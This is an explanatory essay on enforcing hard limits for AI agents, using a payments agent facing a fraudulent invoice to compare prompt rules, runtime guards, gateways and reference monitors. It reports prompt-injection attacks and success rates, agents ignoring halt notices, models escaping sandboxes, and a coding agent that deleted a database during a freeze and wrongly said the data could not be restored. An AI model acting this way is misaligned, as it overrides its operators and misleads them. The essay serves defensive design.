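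AgenticRei, a prototype by Joshi and colleagues, has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. An obligation is a duty that follows from a permitted action, and a dispensation waives it. Their example is another payments agent. It may not make a high-value payment unless a treasury officer has approved it, and a separate rule gives the approval priority over the prohibition. An approved payment creates an obligation to file a report with the US authorities within 15 days, unless the recipient belongs to an exempt category. AgenticRei records the deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it, but it cannot make the agent file the report. Schneider identified this limit for any monitor that can only stop actions.

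Making the threshold part of the policy is meant to prevent "authority creep", in which staff relax an agent's limits one at a time until it has far more power than anyone decided to give it. Someone then has to authorise any increase in the threshold, and the log identifies the version of the policy behind each decision.

The paper's evaluation consists of worked examples and a speed measurement of under 10 milliseconds per decision, with no test against attacks. The payments example also shows how easily an exact policy can miss its purpose. The policy refuses anything that no rule permits, and it permits payments only with treasury approval, so on its own it would refuse even a 50-dollar payment without that approval. The paper acknowledges that writing such policies requires expertise in both governance and logic.

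### When the harm resists exact definition

The main objection to these rules is that the harms operators care about most can't often be reduced to amounts and account numbers. If a listed supplier invoices the company 4,900 euros for goods it ordered but never received, the invoice passes every rule in the table. An honest supplier that has just changed banks fails the payee rule. Exact rules can therefore miss fraud and stop legitimate business, and staff may come to trust whatever the harness lets through.

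Operators can look for a better proxy, a fact that a program can check and that usually accompanies the harm. Undelivered goods leave no delivery record in the warehouse system, so the harness could require the order, delivery record and invoice to agree before it releases a payment. Accountants have long used this check, called three-way matching. It would block payment of the 4,900-euro invoice, as long as the agent can't write to the warehouse records. It works less well for services such as legal advice, which leave no warehouse record.

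The operator can also narrow the task until exact rules cover most of what could go wrong. An agent that pays only rent, electricity and other regular bills needs a short list of payees and a narrow range of amounts for each. Alternatively, the agent could prepare every payment for a clerk to release. Both options save less labour than the company hoped, but the operator no longer has to define "suspicious" for every invoice a stranger might send.

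The remaining cases can go to a person. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the agent report what it tried, which condition it could not meet and what the person needs to decide. Referring cases to a person is practical only if they are rare, and a person can be deceived too. In the AgentDojo tests by Shi and colleagues, 6 per cent of the policy changes the model proposed needed approval, though the rate might be very different in an accounts department.

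If a fraudulent invoice gets past all of these controls, the daily limit still caps that day's loss at 20,000 euros. The company can calculate this figure in advance without defining fraud.

### Policies drafted by a language model

Writing rules by hand is slow, so several projects have had a language model draft them. *AgentSpec* gave OpenAI's o1 a description of each agent and some sample rules. For the coding agent and the robot, it also supplied a tenth of the dangerous cases as examples. On the remaining cases, the drafted rules stopped 87 per cent of the risky code and, according to the paper, 96 per cent of the robot's hazardous tasks. The 96 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the paper also reports it as the rules' precision, which is a different quantity. For the driving system, o1 received no example cases, and the drafted rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

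The model's failures in writing rules are more useful to an operator than the averages. A rule to protect important system files covered only the files in the examples. A rule about putting down lit candles did not check whether the candle was lit. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Given the vague instruction not to pour liquids in ways that cause harm, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. A payments policy drafted by a model could fail similarly, for example by blocking only the one fraudulent account in its examples.

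*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, in which a model turns a written policy into Python checks and yes-or-no questions for a second model to answer before an agent acts. The researchers found that the most important instruction to the drafting model was that a condition nobody has discussed does not count as ruled out. Without that instruction, the model drafted a test for a phone-support agent that treated the roaming step as complete if the customer was not travelling, and the test passed even when nobody had asked about travel. In an accounts department, the same mistake could lead an agent to treat an invoice as undisputed because nobody had looked for a dispute.

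JevAct also discards any question that leads the second model to report a confident violation in more than 10 per cent of past calls. The filter does not consider whether those calls were wrong, so it could remove a rule that agents often break along with the badly worded ones. In tests on customer-service tasks, JevAct improved all eight agents in a telecoms setting, but results for an airline were mixed. It would not serve as a hard stop, because after two rejected attempts to change a customer's records, the harness carries out the next proposal without checking it.

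If a model can also revise the policy during a run, someone has to control what the revisions allow. *Progent* uses a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, to compare the old and new versions. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a revision $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

so the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. Anything else needs approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on the grounds that hostile text in a tool result may cause an update to relax the rules, and that the guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies. The solver answers the first criticism only if the approver actually refuses bad changes. An operator who sets approval to automatic, as the researchers did to simulate a careless user, loses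 that protection. The solver doesn't address the second criticism at all, because it compares two policies with each other and not with what the company wanted.

A person should make that comparison before the policy takes effect. The reviewer should check that every line of the written policy has a rule and that every rule corresponds to a line. For each rule, the reviewer should also trace where the program gets its facts, since a predicate called `is_approved` is worthless if it searches the invoice for the word "approved". The reviewer should then check what the rule does when it triggers, because a drafted rule may return a message to the agent when the company wanted the agent to halt. The operator should give the drafting model only the policy and the tool descriptions, and the drafting should be finished before the agent opens the mailbox.

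The reviewer should then test the rules on cases with known answers. A payment of exactly 5,000 euros to a listed account, with a valid order and room in the daily total, should go through. A payment of 5,000.01 euros should end the run, as should a payment of 4,900 pounds, a payment of minus 3,000 euros, and any payment while the finance system is offline. The reviewer can also test the rules on last month's genuine invoices to see whether they would block legitimate payments, such as rent.

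## Why a stop condition written in the prompt is not hard

The company could skip most of this programming and copy its policy into the agent's standing instructions. The model would then receive the 5,000-euro limit at every step, and it would usually comply. But the limit would not be hard, for reasons that do not depend on how capable the model is:

1. Any text in the context can influence which action the model proposes.
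2. Strangers write some of that text.
3. A rule that exists only in the context has no effect except through the actions the model proposes.
4. A stop condition is hard only if strangers' text cannot influence whether it holds.

It follows that a rule that exists only in the context is not a hard stop condition.

The notation of He and colleagues, in which the model draws its action from a distribution $\pi$, makes the gap exact. Let $r$ be the operator's rule, $o$ the retrieved text and $V$ the set of actions that break the rule. A harness that carries out every proposal is certain to keep to the limit only if

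$$\pi(V \mid r, o) = 0 \quad \text{for every } o$$

An operator can test the agent on many invoices and find that the probability is low for all of them, but nobody can test every invoice that someone might write. A program that compares the amount with 5,000 refuses any payment over that limit, however likely the model was to propose it.

An accounts mailbox receives email from strangers. People disagree about how much influence that text still has over a well-trained model, and whether an operator needs a hard stop at all if the influence is small.

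### Training a model to rank instructions

The best-known way to reduce this influence comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), in which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. The developer ranks above the user, and the user ranks above tool results. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a user's instruction overriding the system's instruction to be safe, and a prompt injection as a tool response overriding the user.

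Later work has extended the training. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used one model to rewrite half of a set of user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt, then used reinforcement learning to reward another for obeying the system prompt while still helping with the rest of the request. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) covers five levels, with data and tool outputs at the bottom, so the model has ten pairs of levels to learn. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that looks for weaknesses so the company can fix them before wider release.

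However, a ranking only settles conflicts. Under the five-level scheme, a model that receives compatible instructions from two levels should follow both. An invoice might contain an instruction to send a copy of the payment confirmation to a second address, which may not conflict with anything the company wrote. OpenAI's rule that tool outputs have no authority would cover this case, but the model still has to apply it.

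The line on the 48,000-euro invoice is harder to handle because it includes a factual claim that someone in the company has already waived the limit. Even a model that ranked instructions perfectly would have to decide whether to believe the claim.

Models also can't always tell instructions from information by looking at the text. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an agent told not to share project details outside its organisation, which retrieves the same email in two situations. The email is only information in the first, but amounts to a request to share the details in the second. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the word "idealized" for the view that a system prompt should defeat attacks through documents and tool outputs.

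Operators often respond to a failure by strengthening the wording. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes tests of prompts about the ranking itself, some vague, some explicit, and some with a fallback such as asking for clarification. Response bias is a model's general readiness to refuse, and discriminability is how well it separates requests it should refuse from the rest. If the title's finding carries over to invoices, an accounts department that adds capital letters and warnings may mostly get an agent that refers more invoices, including honest ones, to the clerk.

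### Marking data as data

Designers can also mark retrieved text so the model can recognise it. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted input apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. ASIDE, an experimental architecture from 2025, marks data inside the model by rotating the numerical representation of each data token.

A mark that the harness adds is better evidence of where text came from than anything in the text itself, since the author of an invoice should not be able to forge the mark. But the agent still needs the payment details from the invoice, so the marked text must affect some aspects of the payment and not others. Because the mark is just another input to the model, only the model's training separates the permitted effects from the rest.

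An operator could also keep the invoice away from the model that chooses the action. That would remove the invoice's influence, but it is a change to the program around the model, not a rule in the prompt.

### How often current models give way

AI companies publish the results of attacks on their own models in documents called system cards. The 2026 cards show rapid progress and results that vary widely between test conditions. VentureBeat reported the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February and the browser tests of Opus 4.8 in May. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and Schneier's (2026) post *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* cover the July results for Opus 5.

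| Model | Test conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, no added safeguards | None in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking, no added safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, thinking on, no added safeguards | 31.5% of attempts |
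| Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, with safeguards | 0.5% of attempts |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Mixed benchmark | 0.5% at one attempt, 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5 | Mixed benchmark | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |

The mixed benchmark has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and British and American government institutes after Claude models had almost saturated the previous test. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5 per cent of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model not made by Anthropic, and 20 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

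Newer models have done at least as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13 per cent robust to indirect injection and 99.99 per cent robust to direct attacks. The indirect score is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' email. OpenAI and Anthropic report different tests, so these scores can't be used to rank their models against each other.

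Gray Swan launched its own comparison of AI models late in the year. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 tries in 2.3 per cent of cases, with Anthropic's models close behind. The figure was 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An accounts department that switched to a cheaper model could therefore lose nearly all of its protection against these attacks without changing a word of the prompt.

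None of these figures is the rate for an accounts department, because a benchmark may contain few attacks like the line on the invoice, which changes only the amount and the account number. OpenAI writes that its latest models already score close to the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests, so a high score is now weak evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and reported that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat most of them.

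### What a rate of 0.5 per cent amounts to

Suppose an attack on the accounts-payable agent succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time, as it did for Opus 4.8 at one attempt on the mixed benchmark. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.995^{1000}$, or about 99.3 per cent. A fraudster could make that many attempts in a year by sending four invoices each working day.

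The formula assumes that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, which is not true of real attempts. For Opus 4.8, it predicts a 7.2 per cent chance of success within 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 5.5 per cent. The gap can be much wider. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for Opus 4.5, an older model, of 4.7 per cent at one attempt, 33.6 per cent at ten and 63 per cent at 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38 per cent at ten and 99 per cent at 100. Presumably some attacks fail no matter how often they are repeated. The 99.3 per cent is therefore probably too high for a fraudster who keeps sending similar invoices, although one who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

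If attempts succeed 0.5 per cent of the time on average, 1,000 of them will produce five successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If only a prompt rule limits payments, five successful invoices for 48,000 euros each would cost the company 240,000 euros.

Some operators can reasonably accept such a rate. If an agent sorts newsletters into folders, an attack might put one in the wrong folder, and the user can move it back. Programming a hard limit for this agent would cost more than the mistakes it prevented. An operator can estimate the expected loss by multiplying the rate by the likely number of attempts and the loss from each successful one, then compare it with the cost of a better control.

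That calculation needs a maximum loss per successful attack. For newsletters, the maximum is obvious. In the accounts department, the 5,000-euro payment limit was supposed to set it. But the company is calculating what it could lose if the model ignores that limit, so it can't assume that losses will stay below 5,000 euros.

### Asking a running agent to stop

Injection tests measure whether hostile text can make a model do something it shouldn't. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, June 2026), a single-author preprint, measures whether an agent stops when it receives a legitimate notice to stop. It proposes the Recuse Signal, a standard line of text that a server can show to an agent. The signal relies on cooperation, like the robots.txt files that site owners use to ask web crawlers to stay away from parts of a site. A "deny" notice is a request not to start, and a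 "halt" notice is a request to stop immediately, even mid-task.

The first experiment tested the deny notice by having agents log in to a server and report its free disk space. The server's login banner prohibited automated access. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withdrew in all five runs, and Claude Code withdrew in both of its runs. Without the notice, the two OpenAI models always completed the task. When the system prompt added that the server's owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four runs out of five, but GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew.

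Munirathinam thinks Claude Code was right to give more weight to the server's banner than to a claim of authorisation in its prompt, because such a claim could be false. The result is less reassuring for an operator who relies on prompt rules, since the banner was retrieved text and it overrode the system prompt. Here the banner made the agent more careful, but other retrieved text might not have that effect.

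In a larger experiment, with 20 runs per model for each notice, cooperation varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in every run with a deny notice, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, registered the banner in only three runs and withdrew in none of them. Munirathinam also tried two milder notices. A "throttle" notice, meant to slow agents down, had no measurable effect. A "warn" notice was meant to make agents mention the warning and carry on, but no agent mentioned it in 100 runs.

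Stopping an agent partway through its work was harder. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. After the first or second command, a halt notice appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. Neither model stopped in any of the 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. They acknowledged the notice in all 20 runs where it was a message in the conversation, typically after finishing the work, but in none of the 20 where it was in the command output.

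When Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in the command output, GPT-4o-mini again never stopped, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs. With so few runs, Gemini's true stopping rate could be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent.

The last experiment compared cooperation with enforcement on a simulated task. Six models from four vendors each had 20 runs in which obeying a halt notice was left to the model. They stopped in 28 of the 120 runs, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. In another 120 runs, the harness scanned each tool result for the notice and ended the loop when it found one, and all 120 stopped. Munirathinam points out that the program was built to produce this result, so it isn't evidence about the models' behaviour. The experiment did confirm that the code worked with all six models' ways of calling tools and caused no false stops in 60 runs without a notice.

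The samples are small, most of the models were old by mid-2026, and the tasks were short and harmless. Some agents may have been finishing their work, and the paper's yes-or-no measure cannot distinguish that from disregarding the stop condition. Two more commands do little harm when they only read a server's memory use, but an agent that releases payments could release two more.

The interceptor is not a hard stop condition in the sense used here, because it looks for the notice in retrieved text, and anyone who controls that text can leave the notice out. The experiment does show that a harness can end a run without relying on the model to stop, but the operator still has to give the harness a trigger that strangers can't write or remove.

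### The same policy in a prompt and in a program

Munirathinam's halt notices arrived during the task, whereas a company would put its payment limit in the agent's instructions from the start. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. Under its policy, retrieved content can inform an agent's reasoning but can't authorise an action with outside effects. For example, a document that calls a web address an "audit" endpoint does not authorise the agent to send reports there.

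GPT-5.4-mini received 100 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones, in areas including finance, law and software. It was tested with no defence, with the policy at the start of its prompt, and with a guard program that checked each proposed action before it took effect.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% |
| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% |
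| Runtime guard | 4% | 75% |

The policy in the prompt prevented five attacks in 100, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The further drop to 4 per cent with the guard is much less likely to be due to chance. But across the four models in the main tests, the guard also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by 11 to 18 percentage points.

Half of the malicious tasks were direct requests for something harmful, so the figures do not isolate the effect of retrieved text. The guard also uses estimates of how risky an action looks, which can make its decision stricter but can't authorise an action that the task or policy does not cover. On a second benchmark, most of the attacks that got past the guard with two GPT models did so because it had not classified the decisive step as risky.

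### Failures without an attacker

A prompt rule can fail even when every document in the mailbox is honest. Developers train agents to keep going when a task gets difficult, and an agent that does so may also work around a restriction. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when the model runs into difficulties.

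Anthropic has measured a related behaviour in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

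Rules can also drop out of the context when an agent replaces earlier material with a summary. Many agents do this on long tasks because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, calls this compaction and describes the model as OpenAI's first to be natively trained for it, working over millions of tokens in a single task.

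Suppose the clerk tells the agent at the start of a long run not to pay a certain supplier until she has phoned them. Two hundred emails later, the agent's summary might include her request to pay the morning's invoices but omit the exception. The rule would then no longer be in the model's context. The harness can preserve the company's standing instructions by adding them again in full after every summary, but it may not detect that a sentence in the clerk's request is a rule.

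A summary can also make a stranger's claim look like the agent's own record. If the model writes "finance director has waived the limit" in its summary, the context in later steps may no longer show that the claim came from an invoice. An operator can avoid both problems for payment limits by storing the limits outside the context, where no summary can alter them.

The best-known failure of a prompt rule resembles the database deletion that Baracaldo describes. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his social media posts during the project, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the production database, which held records of more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent also told him that he could not restore the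 data, but he tried and succeeded.

Lemkin published the agent's explanation that it had panicked. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The permissions are more informative. The freeze was text in a conversation, while the agent's credentials still allowed it to change the live database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Both measures restrict what the agent can do, regardless of the instructions in its context. Lemkin reported no hostile document, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have saved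 the database.

### What prompt rules are still good for

A prompt rule, such as the instruction to leave large invoices for the clerk, can still keep an agent from running into its hard limits. The operator should state both what the agent must not do and what it must do instead, because a model told only that it can't pay may look for another way to complete the task.

Prompt rules can also cover matters that no program can check. The company might ask the agent to tell the clerk when an invoice's description seems odd for that supplier or its tone is unusually urgent. The agent will miss some of these and flag some honest invoices, but the company loses little by asking as long as the agent can't use its own judgement to waive a limit.

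Munirathinam recommends a cooperative halt notice as a first request that lets an agent stop gracefully and records who asked it to stop and when. An agent that cooperates can report which invoices it has paid and which remain, so the clerk doesn't have to piece this together from the logs. The harness should set a short deadline for this report and refuse further payments in the meantime.

For the 48,000-euro invoice, the company could instruct the agent to report any document that mentions payment limits or approvals. The harness does not read the line about the finance director. But if the model follows the instruction, the clerk learns that someone is trying to defraud the company and can warn colleagues who pay invoices by hand.

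## Where outside the model a stop can be enforced

A proposed payment passes through several programs on its way from the model to the bank, and the company could put its limits in any of them. The harness receives the proposal first, a gateway may then check it, the network carries it, and the finance system sends the money. These programs have different information about the payment, and different people in the company control them. If a limit is in the wrong place, a fraudulent payment can bypass it, even if the limit works correctly on every payment it receives.

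### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for such checkpoints since 1972, when Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. He set three criteria: the monitor must check every relevant access, with no way to bypass it; the programs it governs must not be able to modify it; and it must be small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) audits defences for AI agents against these criteria.

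*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles drawn from experience with shared computers. One of them, complete mediation, expands on Anderson's first criterion by requiring a check on every access to every object, including during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Suppose the accounts department has a nightly script that resends failed payments. If the script contacts the bank directly, a payment that failed in the afternoon could go out at night, after the company had frozen all payments. The script must either use the same check as the agent or receive the same scrutiny as the check itself.

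Complete mediation also requires reliably identifying who makes each request. A payment tool shouldn't take the caller's identity from the call's arguments, because the model writes those. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a proxy that sits between an agent and its tools and enforces policy. The platform attaches the agent's registered identity to each call, outside the arguments that the agent controls.

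Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed since. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give a hypothetical example involving a customer-support agent. The organisation grants a third-party scheduling component broad access at startup. An attacker compromises the component and, because the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, reaches account functions that should have required a new check each time. The accounts-payable policy avoids this by checking the payee list at every payment.

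The company's payee list already follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, which is to grant access only where a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder defend the principle because people usually notice the resulting mistakes sooner. A genuine supplier missing from the payee list will soon ask where the money is, but a company that relies on a list of forbidden accounts may not notice a missing entry until the money has gone.

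Mistakes in the check are just as easy to miss, because honest use doesn't reveal them. An accounts department could process invoices for a year without discovering that its 5,000-euro limit had never worked. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore want protection mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line. *Ring-0 by Default* cites the seL4 operating-system kernel as evidence that real software can meet Anderson's standard of verification.

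Code that compares an amount with 5,000 is far smaller than a kernel, but the check works only if it receives the right number. In *If Agents Were Angels*, a connector translates each request into the typed values that the policy expects. The design assumes that the connector captures the whole request and that the receiving system carries it out as the connector interpreted it. Suppose the model writes the amount as "48.000", which means forty-eight thousand in much of Europe. If the connector reads this as 48 and the finance system reads it as 48,000, the check passes and the company pays 48,000. The company can prevent this by sending the finance system the number that the connector checked, not the model's original text.

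Operators can check some rules automatically. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* uses the policy language Cedar, which has an analysis tool that finds conflicting rules, rules with no effect and policies that refuse everything. The tool's findings apply to the real system only if the policy's description of a request matches what the connector produces.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a monitor called ARM as meeting all three of Anderson's criteria. ARM is a proxy between the program that runs the model and the server that provides the model's tools. It runs as a separate process, and the agent can't modify ARM's rules. Each tool call passes through four layers of deterministic checks, which developers can test separately, and any layer can block the call.

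However, ARM can't ensure by itself that nothing bypasses it. The paper assumes the operator has left no other path to the tools. According to *Ring-0 by Default*, a check outside the model can be impossible to bypass only on the path it covers, and Anderson's criteria test a mechanism, not a whole system. A company with a flawless payment gateway could therefore still lose money through its online banking page.

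### Six places for a stop

The company can put a stop in six main places. They differ in what information is available to a check, what the check would miss, and who can change it.

| Place | Available information | What a check there misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The model's input and output, number of requests, cost | Actions already sent; models reached through another account | IT team and model provider |
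| Harness | The run's history and every proposed tool call | Other runs; what a script does once it has started | The agent's developers |
| Tool gateway | Arguments of every call sent through it, from all runs | Actions by any other route | Security or platform team |
| Credentials | The account in use and the operations it may perform | Misuse of permitted operations | Administrators of the finance system |
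| Network | Destination and volume of traffic | Amount and payee, if the traffic is encrypted | Network team |
| Finance system | Every payment made through it, the payee list, any freeze | The document that prompted the payment | Finance department and software vendor |

Without access to its model, an agent can't propose another action. The company can send all requests to the model through a proxy that counts them and refuses any beyond the limit for a run. The proxy could also check each proposed payment before the harness receives it, although it would have to interpret the output format of every model the company uses. The proxy is a good place for an emergency switch, but cutting off the model does not recall a payment that the harness has already sent.

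The harness is the best place to end a run, because it controls the loop. The hooks in Anthropic's Claude Code run there, as did the interceptor that stopped all 120 runs in Munirathinam's experiment. A hook can check a command before the harness executes it, but it does not check each step the command takes. A coding agent's tools may also run on the same computer as its harness. If the hook's script is in a folder where the agent can write, the agent can edit the script, just as it could edit a spending limit in an editable settings file.

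A gateway is a separate program, so the operator can run it on a computer the agent cannot access. It can also total payments across several runs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor in this position. The monitor builds a description of the proposed action, including the tool's arguments and labels for the data involved, then queries a policy engine. It releases the action only if the engine allows it. After a denial, the caller receives an explanation and can try something else.

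A gateway can't directly end a loop that runs in another program, but it can record that a run has broken a limit and refuse every later call from that run, including harmless ones. If the agent has no other way to affect the outside world, this has nearly the same effect as a halt. The model can still produce text, which the company pays for, until the harness ends the loop.

Credentials can make the gateway much harder to bypass. In the same design, the monitor can add a credential to an approved web request on the server side, so the agent never needs to hold it. A script that contacted the finance system directly would then lack the credential. The company can also give the agent its own login, with permission to pay listed suppliers but not to edit the list. Many business systems, though, offer only broad permissions such as "may make payments", with no limit on the amount, so an agent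 allowed to pay 48 euros could also pay 48,000.

Network rules can't enforce a payment limit, because the harness contacts the same finance system whatever the amount. They are more useful for blocking other ways to make payments. If the agent's computer can reach only the mailbox, the model and the gateway, the agent can't log in to the bank's website or send a request to a payment service nobody anticipated.

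The finance system is the last place inside the company where a payment can be stopped, and it receives payment requests from clerks and other programs as well as from the agent. A limit set there still applies if the developers replace the harness. But the finance system may not be able to tell the agent from a clerk unless they have separate logins, and rejecting a payment doesn't necessarily end the run that proposed it.

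### The 48,000-euro payment at three checkpoints

Suppose the line about the finance director has persuaded the model. The agent has read the mailbox and looked up the supplier, and its third call is roughly this:

```
release_payment(
    account        = <the new account>,
    amount         = 48000.00,
    currency       = "EUR",
    invoice        = "1183",
    purchase_order = ""
)
```

The company has already paid 12,000 euros that day. It enforces its limits in the harness, the gateway and the finance system, so that a mistake in one doesn't expose the bank account.

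| Checkpoint | Inputs | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool name; three calls so far | Is the tool permitted, and is this call within the limit of 40? | Pass |
| Harness | Amount and currency | Is the payment at most 5,000 euros? | Halt |
| Gateway | Amount and currency; day's total of 12,000 euros | Is the payment at most 5,000 euros, and would the day's total stay within 20,000? | Refuse this and all later calls from the run |
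| Gateway | Account number; payee list | Is the account on the list? | Refuse this and all later calls from the run |
| Finance system | Agent's login and its limit; payment details; payee list | May this login make this payment to this account? | Reject and alert the clerk |

Normally the harness would end the run before the call reached the gateway. The gateway would receive the call only if the harness check had failed, perhaps because a developer had removed the check by mistake while rewriting the loop. The finance system would receive the call only if the gateway had failed too, or if the agent had found a way around it.

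*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how a monitor can keep a record such as the day's total. When the agent proposes call $t_k$ in state $s_k$, the monitor first calculates the state that the call would produce:

$$s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$$

If the policy permits the new state, the monitor runs the tool and saves $s'_{k+1}$. Otherwise it blocks the call, discards the new state and keeps $s_k$. Here $s_k$ is 12,000 euros and the payment would raise the total to 60,000, so the gateway refuses it. The total stays at 12,000, so the rejected sum doesn't use up the allowance for honest suppliers.

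That design then sends the agent feedback so it can recover, which makes this a block. To enforce a halt, the gateway must also record that the run has ended and store that record separately from the total. If it discarded both together, it would treat the next call from the same run as the start of a new one.

The three checkpoints provide less protection if they share a weakness. For example, if all three read the payee list from one copy on the gateway, anyone who can alter that copy can defeat them all. The finance system should use its own records, and the company should use a test account to test each checkpoint with the others switched off.

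### When the agent has a second route

The company might later give the agent a browser to download invoices from suppliers' websites. The finance system also has a web page where clerks enter payments, and the browser is still logged in as the clerk. A hostile invoice leads the agent to open that page, type in 48,000 euros and the new account number, and click "pay".

If an agent makes a payment by operating the finance system through a clerk's account, the request never reaches the gateway in front of the payment tool. The harness receives only keystrokes and clicks, none of them labelled as a payment. The finance system treats the instruction as the clerk's, and the clerk may have a limit of 50,000 euros and permission to add payees. The company could therefore lose the money even if all the checks work as intended.

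A shell, which runs commands on a computer, creates a similar gap because the model can write a script that contacts the finance system. The harness could search the command for suspicious words, but the script might assemble the address from fragments or download more code when it runs.

*ClawLess* (2026) addresses this problem by checking system calls, which programs use to ask the operating system to open a file or use the network. Scripts make system calls too, so its monitor also covers code that the agent writes or downloads. Operators think in terms of permission to read or write a file, but Linux has several calls for each, and some calls need different permissions depending on their arguments. *ClawLess* therefore maps system calls to the permissions in its policies.

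The mismatch would be greater for payments. At the system-call level, a bank transfer is typically encrypted data sent to a network address. A monitor there could block the script from contacting the finance system, but it couldn't read the amount to check it against the 5,000-euro limit. The company should therefore use system-call or network rules to block the script's direct access to the finance system, and apply the payment limit at the gateway, where the amount is available.

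The browser could run in a separate environment with access only to suppliers' websites and no company logins. If the agent needs the finance system's web page, the company should give it a login with its own limit. Moving the limit into the finance system would cover payments made through both routes there, but not money that leaves some other way. The agent might find a company card saved on a shopping site and use it to buy gift cards.

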